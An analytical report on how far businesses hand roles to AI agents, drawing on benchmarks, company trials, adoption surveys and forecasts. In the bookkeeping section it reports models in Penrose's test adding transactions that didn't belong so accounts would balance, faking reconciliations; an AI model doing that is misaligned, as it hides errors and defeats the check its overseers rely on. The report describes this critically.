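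Suppose shop managers spend 30% of their week on orders and emails that Claude already does alone, 20% on rotas and reports that they write with Claude's help, and 50% on the shop floor. Their observed exposure is 30% plus half of 20%, or 40%. But an owner can't hand 40% of the job to Claude, because the tasks depend on each other. Good orders require knowledge of the shop floor, as the egg order at the Stockholm café showed.

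Exposure also counts an hour spent paying suppliers the same as an hour spent writing shelf labels, although a payment mistake can cost thousands of dollars. Exposure is a reasonable guide to where people will use AI, but a poor guide to which jobs an agent could hold.

A sudden leap in one skill could still change any ranking, but there is some evidence against such leaps. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found that AI mostly improves gradually across many tasks at once. For the study, experienced workers made over 60,000 evaluations of AI's work on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. If AI keeps improving this way, the order in which firms hand over roles will depend heavily on the cost of errors, the cost of checking and the law. The study covers only tasks that a language model could plausibly do, so it provides little evidence about cooking or driving.

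### What people delegate today

The June 2026 Anthropic Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026), an analysis of how people use Claude, rates from 1 to 5 how much Claude decides for itself. People give Claude the least freedom in calculations and translations, and the most in apps, websites, games and presentations. These ratings measure freedom over the content of the work, so an agent that designs a whole website may still have no authority to spend money on it.

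An agent's autonomy depends on the product as well as the task. A typical blog post takes 13 rounds of conversation in Anthropic's chat and office products, but a single human prompt in Claude Code. Across all outputs, Claude Code sessions score 0.37 points higher for autonomy, and about two-thirds of that gap comes from people delegating more of the work on the same tasks. Much of the gap remains when Anthropic compares only sessions that used its Sonnet models. This supports Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy is partly a design decision.

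People stay more involved in better-paid work. Conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations use about twice as many tokens as those from the worst-paid third. Claude writes more in each turn, but users also take 1.53 times as many turns. The comparison is indirect because Anthropic infers the occupation from the task and doesn't know the user's actual job.

Management is the clearest example of a role people haven't delegated to AI. Managers make up 23% of respondents to Anthropic's survey of Claude users, but management tasks account for only 4% of sessions, so managers seem to use Claude mainly for other things. Many respondents, especially experienced ones, said AI lacks judgement and the ability to manage people. They may be biased towards valuing their own skills, but the dismissal at Andon Market gives their view some support.

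Firms that build Claude into their own software delegate more to it than people who chat with it do. In January 2026, Anthropic found that collaboration accounted for just over half of conversations in its chat product, while automation made up most of the traffic from firms' software. Semafor's *Anthropic report shows scale of AI threat to jobs* (2025) put the share of companies using Claude for "full task delegation" at three-quarters. But a firm can delegate the whole task of writing a report without letting the agent act on the report.

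### Professional documents and freelance projects

Two large tests come closer to measuring paid work than exposure scores do, but their results seem to conflict. Models match or beat professionals most of the time on one test, while the best model fails nearly four in five projects on the other.

#### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), an OpenAI study, tested how well models produce the documents, spreadsheets and other files that professionals make at work. It covers 44 mostly digital occupations from the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. For 220 of them, other experts in the same occupation compared the models' work with a human's without being told which was which.

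When the test launched, experts rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score, 74% (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*). Later results are harder to compare with human work. Artificial Analysis (2026) runs its own version of the test, which ranks models against each other and includes no human work. On that version, GPT-6 Astra needed 24 turns per task, while Claude Opus 5 needed 60.

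Patwardhan and colleagues gave the models everything they needed in a single prompt and left out tasks that depend on proprietary software, unwritten knowledge or communication between people, which make up much of a manager's day. The models did worse when the researchers supplied less context. An agent in a role has to notice what it hasn't been told and ask about it. HiL-Bench measures this ability, and Scale Labs lists a top score of about 80%, with GPT-6 Astra at 65%.

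#### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects bought from freelancers, most of whom were found on the marketplace Upwork. The projects include product animations, floor plans, music arrangements and data analysis. They took the freelancers 28.9 hours on average and cost a median of $200. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

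The best agent at launch succeeded on six of 240 projects (2.5%). In October 2026, Scale Labs, which runs the evaluations, listed Claude Opus 5.5 first with 21.25% and GPT-6 Astra second with 20.83%, a difference of one project.

Better equipment probably explains part of the increase. The first agents had an hour per project and software that was often poorly suited to the work. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents now get up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a critic agent that opens their files and checks them against the brief. The CEO agent in Anthropic's office shop seems to have had less independent information, which may be why this critic is more useful.

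#### Why the scores differ

The kind of work explains much of the gap. GDPval tasks mostly involve research and writing, while the freelance projects mostly involve images, video, sound and 3D models, which language models have more trouble with. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen.

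Task length now looks like a weak explanation for the gap, though Brand and Burnham also cite it because the freelance projects take people about four times as long. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less successful on projects that had taken freelancers longer. A third test, APEX-Agents, supports this. Its banking, consulting and law tasks take experts about two hours, yet the top score in February 2026 was only 30%. The agents had to search through cluttered folders, and the designers had deliberately made the tasks hard for models.

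The standard of judgement may matter too, because an expert can prefer a model's report to a colleague's even if neither is good enough to send to a client. Human graders in GDPval agreed with each other only 71% of the time. The freelance evaluators agreed about 94% of the time, but agreement was easy to reach because almost all the work they judged failed.

The freelance scores look worse when the hand-over condition is applied. The Center for AI Safety allowed Claude Fable 5 up to $150 per project, and the agent succeeded on 15.8% of projects. The average project cost $633, so a client who tried the agent first and paid a freelancer whenever it failed would save an average of about $100 per project in freelancer fees, but might spend up to $150 on the agent. This assumes that the agent is equally likely to succeed on cheap and expensive projects. A client who gave the agent only the work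 it does well, such as logos or vocal separation, could still save money.

Neither test covers a whole role. GDPval tests single pieces of work, and the Remote Labor Index excludes customer service, tutoring and anything whose results take months to judge. Epoch AI observes that models matched experts on GDPval while the economic effects of AI remained muted. Freelance clients seem to be changing what they buy. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. This suggests that many clients want a person who can use AI, though both companies would benefit from that conclusion.

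### Already handed over in part

#### Customer service

A customer service agent decides how to answer, when to pass a customer to a person and, in some firms, whether to give a refund. Most of its errors do little harm, and the firm learns of many of them because customers complain.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, made the best-known claims about AI in customer service. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant did as much work as 700 full-time staff, that customers were as satisfied as before, and that the average time to resolve a problem had fallen from 11 minutes to under two.

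In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again to handle the cases the assistant handled badly and to ensure that customers could always reach a human. It kept the assistant, though many commentators treated the rehiring as proof that the experiment had failed, and in November 2025 it estimated that the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time staff. If an agent takes the easy two-thirds of chats, the remaining third will be harder on average and will need better staff.

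Other firms have had mixed results. Marc Benioff, chief executive of Salesforce, which sells AI customer service agents, said in September 2025 that the company had cut its own support staff from about 9,000 to 5,000. In August 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 job cuts that followed the introduction of a voice bot. The bank had said the bot reduced calls, but the finance workers' union said calls were rising and team leaders were answering phones.

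Most of these figures come from the firms themselves, and "the work of 700 staff" doesn't mean the agents solved as many problems as 700 people would have. Still, the agents handle real customers every day, mostly at the third grade of autonomy. The difficult minority of cases holds them back, as do customers who learn how to pressure them.

#### Software

Coding agents decide how to change a program, and programmers increasingly let them work without step-by-step approval. This work is unusually well suited to being handed over because automated tests catch many errors within seconds, and a programmer can undo a bad change with one command if it hasn't reached customers.

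Agents' scores depend heavily on how easy the result is to check. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the problems in SWE-Bench Pro V2, a test based on public software projects, according to Scale Labs. But the best agent scored only 59% on restructuring code without changing what it does. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page, the model completes about 64% of the company's internal database migrations, up from 43% for an earlier model. A failed migration can damage a firm's records, so with about 36% failing, a person still has to be in charge even if the agent writes most of the code.

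#### Advertising and prices

Automated systems decide how much to bid for an advertisement and who sees it. No person approves each bid, so individual decisions are at the fourth grade, but the advertiser sets the budget and can stop the campaign. This was true long before language models. Newer agents also do work that people used to do, such as writing the advertisement and choosing the audience.

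A bid costs very little, but an advertiser can misjudge whether thousands of bids are working. eBay once used algorithms to bid on over 100 million search terms. When the economists Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis switched off its advertisements on searches for the word "eBay", 99.5% of the lost clicks came back through free search results. Nearly all the visitors eBay had been paying for would have come anyway, but an agent that optimises clicks would have counted them as evidence that the campaign was a success.

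Pricing software works at a similar grade. In a study published in 2016, Le Chen, Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson identified more than 500 Amazon sellers who appeared to use it. If a seller lists a phone case too cheaply, the loss is small and a price floor limits it. The US property site Zillow relied heavily on algorithms to price homes that it bought, and in 2021 it wrote down their value by $304 million in one quarter and closed its home-buying business. Its mistakes cost more because houses are expensive and it owned the ones it mispriced. It learned what they were worth only when it tried to sell them.

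### Purchasing, bookkeeping and online shops

#### Suppliers

Walmart began testing automated negotiation in 2021 with Pactum, a start-up whose chatbot bargains with suppliers over price and payment terms. Remko van Hoek and colleagues described the trial in Harvard Business Review in 2022. Walmart started with 89 suppliers of things it uses but doesn't resell, such as shopping carts and fleet services. It hoped to reach agreement with 20% of them and did so with 64%. Negotiations took 11 days on average, saved 1.5% and gave Walmart longer to pay.

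Walmart's buyers set limits in advance, and the chatbot closed deals within them. This arrangement is the third grade. The savings were small, but many of these contracts were so minor that no buyer had time to negotiate them. In the hand-over condition, the alternative was a contract nobody had looked at, so the agent didn't have to be very good to improve on it.

Pactum's early system followed a fairly structured script, so its success doesn't show that a language model negotiating freely would do as well. A retailer's most important contracts also involve long relationships and larger potential losses. An agent that saves 1.5% on shopping carts may cost the retailer far more if it drives away the supplier of its best-selling product.

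#### Invoices and books

A bookkeeping agent matches invoices to orders, assigns each payment to an account and prepares the monthly figures. The second grade suits this role because firms usually already have someone who approves payments. Much of the work is moving information between programs. Agents have improved at this quickly, but their success rate is still lower than a firm would accept from a human bookkeeper. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of this kind of workplace automation, compared with 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

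Errors in the books also build on each other. In 2025 Penrose, an accounting software company, had models close a real firm's books month after month. The best models started close to the accountant's figures, but by the end of the year their errors exceeded 15%. Some forced the accounts to balance by adding transactions that didn't belong there. Comparing the books with the bank balance is supposed to reveal errors, so an agent that fakes a match removes the check that makes the role safe to hand over. Newer models would probably do better, but an owner should still have someone other than the agent reconcile the accounts.

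#### Online shops

An agent can do almost all the work of running an online shop through a computer. It can write the product pages, set prices, buy advertising and answer customers, while a warehouse company packs the goods. It also has no staff rota to keep track of. On these grounds, online shops should come well before physical ones.

Early results are poor, however. In Andon Labs' test of newly invented businesses, the agents could set up a shop but attracted very few customers. Attracting customers is also the hardest part for people. Running an established shop with steady orders would be a better first role, because the agent would already have customers.

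### Shopping on someone's behalf

An agent that buys for a person has to know what that person wants and get a fair price. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents did both with real goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each about what they would like to sell and buy. Each employee then got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, and could not consult their owners. This was the fourth grade, and Anthropic says it doesn't think agents should work this way in the real world.

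The agents listed over 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Employees then brought in the goods and exchanged them. Most were satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. One man's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned.

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel and used only one run for the real exchange of goods. In that run, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In two of the others, each employee had a 50% chance of getting an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. This let Anthropic compare different agents while keeping the people and goods the same.

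| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Deals completed | About two more per person with Opus |
| Price for the same item, as seller | $2.68 higher with Opus |
| Price for the same item, as buyer | $2.45 lower with Opus |
| The same broken bicycle, same buyer and seller | $65 with an Opus seller, $38 with Haiku |
| Fairness, where 4 is even | 4.05 for Opus deals, 4.06 for Haiku deals |

The average price was $20.05, so the weaker agent cost its owner about an eighth of the price on a typical deal. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no measurable difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had asked for higher prices in the interview.

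The owners of weaker agents didn't seem to notice. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Chance could easily produce that split in such a small group, so the survey can't show whether people noticed a little or not at all.

The hand-over condition assumes that an owner can at least estimate the loss from errors. That is hard for a person who asks an agent to buy a bicycle, because they see the bicycle and the price but not the price a better agent would have paid. Since nobody sees the loss, reviews and complaints won't correct it. A shopper could compare the price with other offers, but that uses up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

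The trial was also easy because the participants were colleagues who had volunteered and no seller was trying to trick the agents. In an open market, sellers have more to gain from tricking agents, and they can also refuse to deal with them. Amazon, for example, sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over a browser agent that shopped on Amazon for its users. For now, it makes sense for a person to approve expensive purchases before the agent pays, while agents could have more freedom with small repeat purchases under a spending limit.

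### Small premises with staff

A shop or café manager does most of the roles above and also manages staff, perishable stock and a building. The agents in San Francisco and Stockholm reached the third grade for ordering and scheduling, and both businesses lost money. Their owner could have fixed some of the failures with ordinary software that keeps a rota or calculates the bread order, but it is harder to give an agent the knowledge a person gets from being in the room.

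An owner can hand over the manager's role in stages. An agent might order the bread under a spending limit while a human manager deals with the staff. Many small businesses will probably stop there, because the agent then does much of the office work and the owner still has someone to open up in the morning. Handing over the rest of the role is also less valuable, since the human manager may be the person who serves the customers.

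### Licensed, dangerous and physical work

Doctors, lawyers, electricians and care workers come last, for different reasons. A lawyer's work is mostly text, and models do well on it in tests, but a serious mistake can ruin a client, and the law requires a licensed person to be responsible for the work. An electrician's work is also physical, and language models may write excellent plans for rewiring a kitchen long before robots can carry them out.

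Driverless taxis show how a machine can gain a physical, dangerous role. Google started its self-driving car project in 2009. Its successor, Waymo, opened a driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020, and in August 2023 California allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco. The company mapped each area first, tested with people behind the wheel and expanded gradually. Remote staff still give guidance in situations the software can't reliably handle alone.

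Waymo's researchers compared the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries or deaths. Although Waymo studied its own cars, it used crashes that companies must report to regulators. The study also required a lot of driving. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was as low as that of human drivers.

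One accident can undo years of such work. In October 2023 a car from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis a little over a year later.

Licensed work can follow the same route in smaller steps. In January 2026 Utah began a trial in which a system from the start-up Doctronic renews prescriptions for common drugs. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system works alone. If they find no serious errors in those 250, they can be about 95% confident that the serious error rate is below 1.2%. A serious error rate just under 1.2% may be acceptable for a skin cream but not for a blood thinner. Renewals are a small part of a doctor's job, and were chosen because a doctor has already made the original decision to prescribe.

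The taxi precedent applies only partly to business roles. Every taxi in a fleet does nearly the same job, so one car's experience counts as evidence for all of them. Shops sell different things to different people, so an agent's record in one shop is weaker evidence of how it will do in another. A firm that changes its agent's model every few months also has to rebuild much of that record each time.

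### Was a shop a bad place to start?

Shopkeeping comes late in this order because retail margins are thin and most of the labour is physical. At a net margin of 3%, a shop has to sell almost $1,700 of goods to make up for a $50 mistake, and a shop run by an agent still has to pay someone to stock the shelves. Even so, many of the best-known trials are in shopkeeping. A sceptic could argue that Andon Labs and Anthropic chose it because odd incidents, such as a vending machine agent saying it was wearing a blazer, attract press coverage.

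This argument is persuasive about which roles come first. A firm that only wanted to save money would start by giving agents its customer emails or smallest supplier contracts. The losses at Andon Market therefore don't show that agents will fail in those roles.

It is a weaker reason to ignore the shops. A vending machine is one of the cheapest ways to give an agent a whole role with real money, and outsiders can understand every mistake. Customer service agents also face people who want discounts, and purchasing agents also have to remember what they ordered. Claudius revealed both problems at the cost of some tungsten. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index would have missed them, because nobody in those tests haggles and the work ends when the agent hands in a file.

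| Role | Grade reached | Evidence | Limiting factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Acts under review for routine cases | Klarna's assistant took two-thirds of chats in its first month | Difficult cases and manipulative customers |
| Software | Acts after approval or under review | 99.4% on a test of code fixes, but 59% on restructuring | Errors that automated tests miss |
| Advertising and prices | No human decision on single bids or prices | eBay paid for clicks it would have got for free | Misleading measures of success; costly goods |
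| Supplier negotiation | Acts within limits that buyers set | Walmart's chatbot reached deals with 64% of 89 suppliers | Larger contracts and long relationships |
| Bookkeeping | Acts after approval | Errors above 15% after a year in Penrose's test | Errors that build up, and faked reconciliations |
| Online shops | Acts under review | 12 sales from 15 new businesses, all at a loss | Finding customers |
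| Shopping for a person | Mostly approval; no human decision in one trial | 186 deals in Project Deal | Losses that the owner can't see |
| Small premises with staff | Acts under review for orders and rotas | One shop and one café, both losing money | Staff, spoilage and knowledge of the premises |
| Driverless taxis | No human driver, with remote help | 85% fewer serious crashes over 56.7 million miles | Slow testing, area by area |
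| Other licensed or manual work | Mostly advice, with narrow trials | Utah's prescription renewals | Rare severe errors, legal responsibility and the need for hands |

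## When forecasters expect this, and how fast firms adopt it

In June 2025, after an AI-run shop in its office had lost money for a month, Anthropic wrote that AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon". It reasoned that better scaffolding and models could fix many of the shop's failures. It gave no date, so the forecast can't be checked.

Even with a date, the forecast would combine separate claims, that a model can do a middle manager's work and that a firm will let it. Having no person make the final decisions would be a further step, which Anthropic wasn't predicting, since a middle manager has a boss. Years can pass between these steps, as they did for Waymo's driverless taxis.

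### When a model can do the work

Most of the famous forecasts are about ability. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that if the trend held, AI systems could do tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks. This follows fairly directly from METR's time horizons. A horizon of 16 hours that doubles every four months passes 80 hours, or two working weeks, in about nine months. But these are 50% horizons, so an agent could meet the forecast and still fail half of those tasks.

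The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, predicts when AI companies will have an "automated coder". A company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering, though it may keep both. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

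Later in 2026 the group moved its dates slightly earlier and explained that the dates assume development goes as fast as is technically possible, with no government slowing it down. The group also judged that progress had been about 70% to 90% as fast as its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, had predicted.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, gets much later dates from its panel of AI experts. In the spring of 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050. These answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The median date from superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, was 2047.

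Much of the gap between 2028 and 2050 comes from different definitions. The panel's AGI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, while an automated coder has to be good at only one occupation. Neither date is of much use to a shop owner, because an agent doesn't need to excel at tax law to order soft drinks, and one that writes excellent software may still order eggs for a café with no stove.

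The definitions don't explain everything. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in July 2026 that agents had advanced more slowly than he expected. His remark carries some weight because Meta is spending heavily on AI and gains nothing by admitting this. His expectations had been high, though. In January 2025 he predicted that Meta and other companies would probably have an AI that year that could work as a mid-level engineer. Agents could fall short of that and still be improving quickly.

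Anthropic launched a survey of Claude users in April 2026, and about 9,700 responded. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year, according to The New Indian Express' *Over 35% of AI users expect the technology to handle most*. Only 10% thought they were likely to lose their job in that time. Many respondents apparently expect AI to be able to do their work well before their employers assign it that work.

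### Why people inside AI companies expect more

Anthropic's employees expect much more from AI than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees in August 2026, asking both groups mostly the same questions. On average, the employees expected AI to be able to do 75% of their own work by 2030, while US workers expected 28% (NDTV, *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*).

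Anthropic employees and US adults largely agree on what AI can do now but disagree about how fast it will improve. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, an Italian report on the survey, says that about a quarter of each group thinks current AI can design, run and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. Nine in ten employees expect AI to do this by 2027, compared with 38% of US adults. Their similar views of current AI suggest that the gap isn't simply due to staff having seen better models.

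The employees' occupations don't explain much of the gap either. US workers in computing, engineering and science expect AI to be able to do 33% of their work by 2030, or 40% if they use it regularly. These figures are much closer to the figure for other US workers than to Anthropic's 75%.

People also disagree about how much time AI saves on tasks that suit it. In the survey, 59% of Anthropic's staff said AI cuts the time they need for such a task by at least three quarters, while only 26% of US adults who use AI at work reported savings that large. Sacher and colleagues put each person's answers into an economic model to calculate the growth those answers implied for 2030. The median was 5.4% for US adults and 17.1% for Anthropic's staff. According to a Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), beliefs about time savings contributed most to this difference.

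But everyone's answers went through the same model, so the calculation can't capture disagreement about how the economy would respond to a given level of AI. Economists do disagree about this, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*. Two economists may give rapid progress the same probability but expect very different economic effects, because they disagree about how quickly firms will adopt the technology and how institutions will respond.

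The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* asked economists about a scenario in which AI is as capable as a highly competent chief executive and robots do housework in any home better than people. On average, they gave a 14% probability that this scenario would best match the world in 2030. If it did, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year. Anthropic's model translates the typical American's expectations into faster growth than economists predict even in this scenario, which probably reflects the model's assumptions more than the public's optimism.

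Anthropic also has a commercial reason to publish high expectations. Before its shares went on sale, it told investors that its model's abilities would soon match or exceed "those of top human experts" in most professional and scientific fields, according to Truthdig's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?*. People who build a product, and in many cases own shares in the company that sells it, are not neutral judges of its future, though the staff may still be sincere and right.

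### When firms let it

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case for slow adoption in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity as a normal technology, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. They distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products and adopting those products, and argue that adoption can go no faster than people, organisations and institutions can change. They therefore expect the large economic effects to take decades.

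Electricity is one of their main examples. At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and gained little. The large gains came about 40 years after the first power stations, once owners had rebuilt their factories around a small motor on each machine and retrained their workers. If agents are like electric motors, a shop that gives an agent its manager's old job will see little benefit until it reorganises the work.

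They also argue that where mistakes can hurt people, organisations have to test a system in the place where they will use it, which is slow. The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. When researchers tested it at a hospital in Michigan, it missed two-thirds of cases and gave many false alarms.

The safety argument matters less for the roles that firms are likely to hand over first, such as processing refunds, where mistakes don't endanger lives. The argument about organisations is more relevant. Some of the best evidence for it comes from Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which drew on 66 interviews by the company's economists at 58 client companies. It found that the most valuable uses of AI often required companies to reorganise roles and workplaces.

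Automation ordered by management often stalled. Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026), a Hungarian account of the study, reports that a good system needs the help of experts, who are reluctant to build their own replacement. One interviewee compared it to digging one's own grave. Some of the AI software that companies bought was out of date within months because newer models had overtaken it. Rapid progress can therefore slow adoption, since an owner who expects a better agent soon has a reason to wait. Only two of the 58 companies had eliminated a role entirely and dismissed someone as a result.

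TechRadar's *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs* points out that Anthropic interviewed only companies that still used Claude, and none that had tried it and given up. The sample therefore probably makes adoption look easier than it is.

The comparison with electricity is imperfect, because a factory owner had to buy motors and rebuild the premises, while a shop owner can subscribe to an agent in an afternoon and cancel it the next month. New companies also have nothing to reorganise. In Anthropic's study, six start-ups built around AI estimated that they would need four times as many employees on average without it. If such companies win customers from older ones, adoption could happen faster than the older companies can change. Six companies' estimates of their own hypothetical staffing are weak evidence, but they show how Narayanan and Kapoor could be wrong.

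The Carnegie Endowment's *The AI Labor Debate* places Narayanan and Kapoor in a "patient" camp that expects AI to affect jobs over several decades. Its "alarmed" camp, which includes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects AI to replace much white-collar work within about a decade. The camps disagree about how fast AI will progress and how much the barriers to adoption matter. Data from firms might settle the second disagreement, but a better AI model wouldn't.

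### What the adoption figures count

Firms seem to predict their own AI adoption well, at least over six months. The US Census Bureau asks a sample of about 1.2 million businesses whether they use AI. The share that did rose from 17.7% in January 2026 to 21.7% in July, according to an analysis by the office company WeWork in Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME’s 2026 Best Colleges Ranking*. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December and May, 20% to 23% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months. The July figure falls within that range. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that firms' plans were also accurate in the first half of 2025.

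Comparisons that span November 2025 are risky because the Census Bureau changed its question that month. It used to ask whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services", and now asks about "any of its business functions". By the Federal Reserve's figures, the adoption rate was a little under 10% on the old question in autumn 2025 and about 18% on the new one at the end of the year. Most of that increase comes from the change in wording.

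What counts as a user matters just as much.

| What the survey or data counts | Share using AI |
|---|---|
| US firms, with the new Census question, around the end of 2025 | 18% |
| The same firms, weighted by how many people they employ | 32% |
| Individuals who use generative AI for work, November 2025 | 41% |
| Businesses that pay for AI, in Ramp's spending data | 46.6% |

The weighted figure comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) and is higher because large firms use AI more. The figure for individuals comes from *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). Ramp, which sells company cards and expense software, argues in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* that spending records are more reliable than the old Census question. Spending records don't depend on how a question is worded, but Ramp's customers may not be typical businesses.

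None of these figures measures how many firms have given an agent a role. A bakery counts as a user whether its owner asks a chatbot to improve an advertisement once a week or an agent orders all its flour. Suppose 220 firms in 1,000 use AI and two of them let an agent buy inventory without approval. If 50 of those 220 firms did so, the Census rate would still be 22%. The rate could also double without any firm handing more decisions to an agent.

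The amount of use is a better guide to adoption, but it is lower than headlines suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor cite survey evidence that about 40% of US adults used generative AI in 2024, but that it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, comes closer to measuring what agents do. Among companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40% said they were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Profits may lag because companies pay for agents before they have reorganised around them, as happened with electric motors, or the agents may not be worth much. The scaling figures also don't measure how much autonomy the agents have, since a company can scale up by giving thousands of employees an agent that asks permission for everything.

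McKinsey also sells advice about AI, so it benefits when clients believe that competitors are moving ahead and that the profits are hard to get without help. Consultancies' forecasts deserve more caution than their surveys. In June 2025, the research firm Gartner predicted that agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions by 2028, up from none in 2024. Nobody has counted day-to-day work decisions, and if they include an advertising system's bids, software was already making more of them than people long before 2024. Gartner also predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027. That prediction is clearer but almost as hard to check, because companies rarely announce the projects they abandon.

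### When no human decides

In one of the few dated predictions about companies with hardly any people, Amodei said in May 2025, with 70% to 80% confidence, that the first billion-dollar company with a single human employee would appear in 2026. As of late November 2026, no company seems to have clearly met that description. A well-documented example that fell short is Base44, a tool for building software. Maor Shlomo started it alone, but it had eight employees by the time the website company Wix bought it for about $80 million in June 2025.

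The start-ups in Anthropic's study fit the same pattern. A company that once needed 40 people and now needs ten has changed a great deal, but it still depends on those ten. Employee counts can also mislead, because a founder can hire contractors and pay other companies to make and deliver the goods. Even a company with one employee has someone in charge, so if Amodei had been right, that would have been evidence of how much work AI can do for one person, not of whether a business can run itself.

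Companies with no human decision-maker have done worse. Andon Labs' shop, café and online start-ups come closest, and all of them have lost money.

People may also give up decisions without meaning to. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that interactive agents there worked six hours for every hour employees worked in August 2026. An agent's hour isn't equivalent to a person's, but somebody still has to check the agent's work. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents wrote would take half the working week. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents.

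Narayanan and Kapoor similarly predicted that a growing share of human work would consist of controlling AI. So far, the company with some of the fastest forecasts supports their prediction. But a person who reads only a tenth of an agent's output no longer approves the rest, so the agent gains autonomy much as it does when an owner approves orders without reading them. This change can happen without a manager announcing it, and adoption surveys would not record it.

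Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, thinks the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, a Chinese report. If he is right, typical firms would be using AI in early 2028 the way Anthropic did in August 2026. A café would probably take longer, because Anthropic's employees work mostly on computers, know the models well and have generous AI budgets.

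### What to look for by the end of 2027

Several of these forecasts will still be unresolved at the end of 2027. Kokotajlo puts even odds on an automated coder by mid-2028, so if none exists by then, six months before his date, that would be only slight evidence against his forecast. The expert panel's date is 2050.

| What to check | Would favour the fast view | Would favour the slow view |
|---|---|---|
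| Agents' success on real tasks of four to eight hours at OpenAI, 35% in its October 2026 estimate | It passes 80%, including on work that software can't check | It barely moves while benchmark scores keep rising |
| A complete scientific study by AI alone, which nine in ten Anthropic employees expect by 2027 | Several studies pass independent review | People still choose the questions or repair the results |
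| Large companies reporting an effect on profit, 37% in McKinsey's survey | More than half do | The share stays near 37% as agents spread |
| Authority to spend | Ordinary firms let agents make large purchases without approval | Firms keep approving purchases even as agents make fewer errors |
| Whole businesses | Shops with an AI manager break even for a year, with independent accounts and few interventions | Such shops still lose money, or belong to companies that sell AI |

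The table leaves out the Census rate because it is consistent with either view. If the rate kept rising at the pace of early 2026, it would reach about a third of firms by the end of 2027, but a third of firms could be using chatbots whether there were few AI managers or many. A new survey question would help more, such as whether any software can spend the firm's money without a person's approval.

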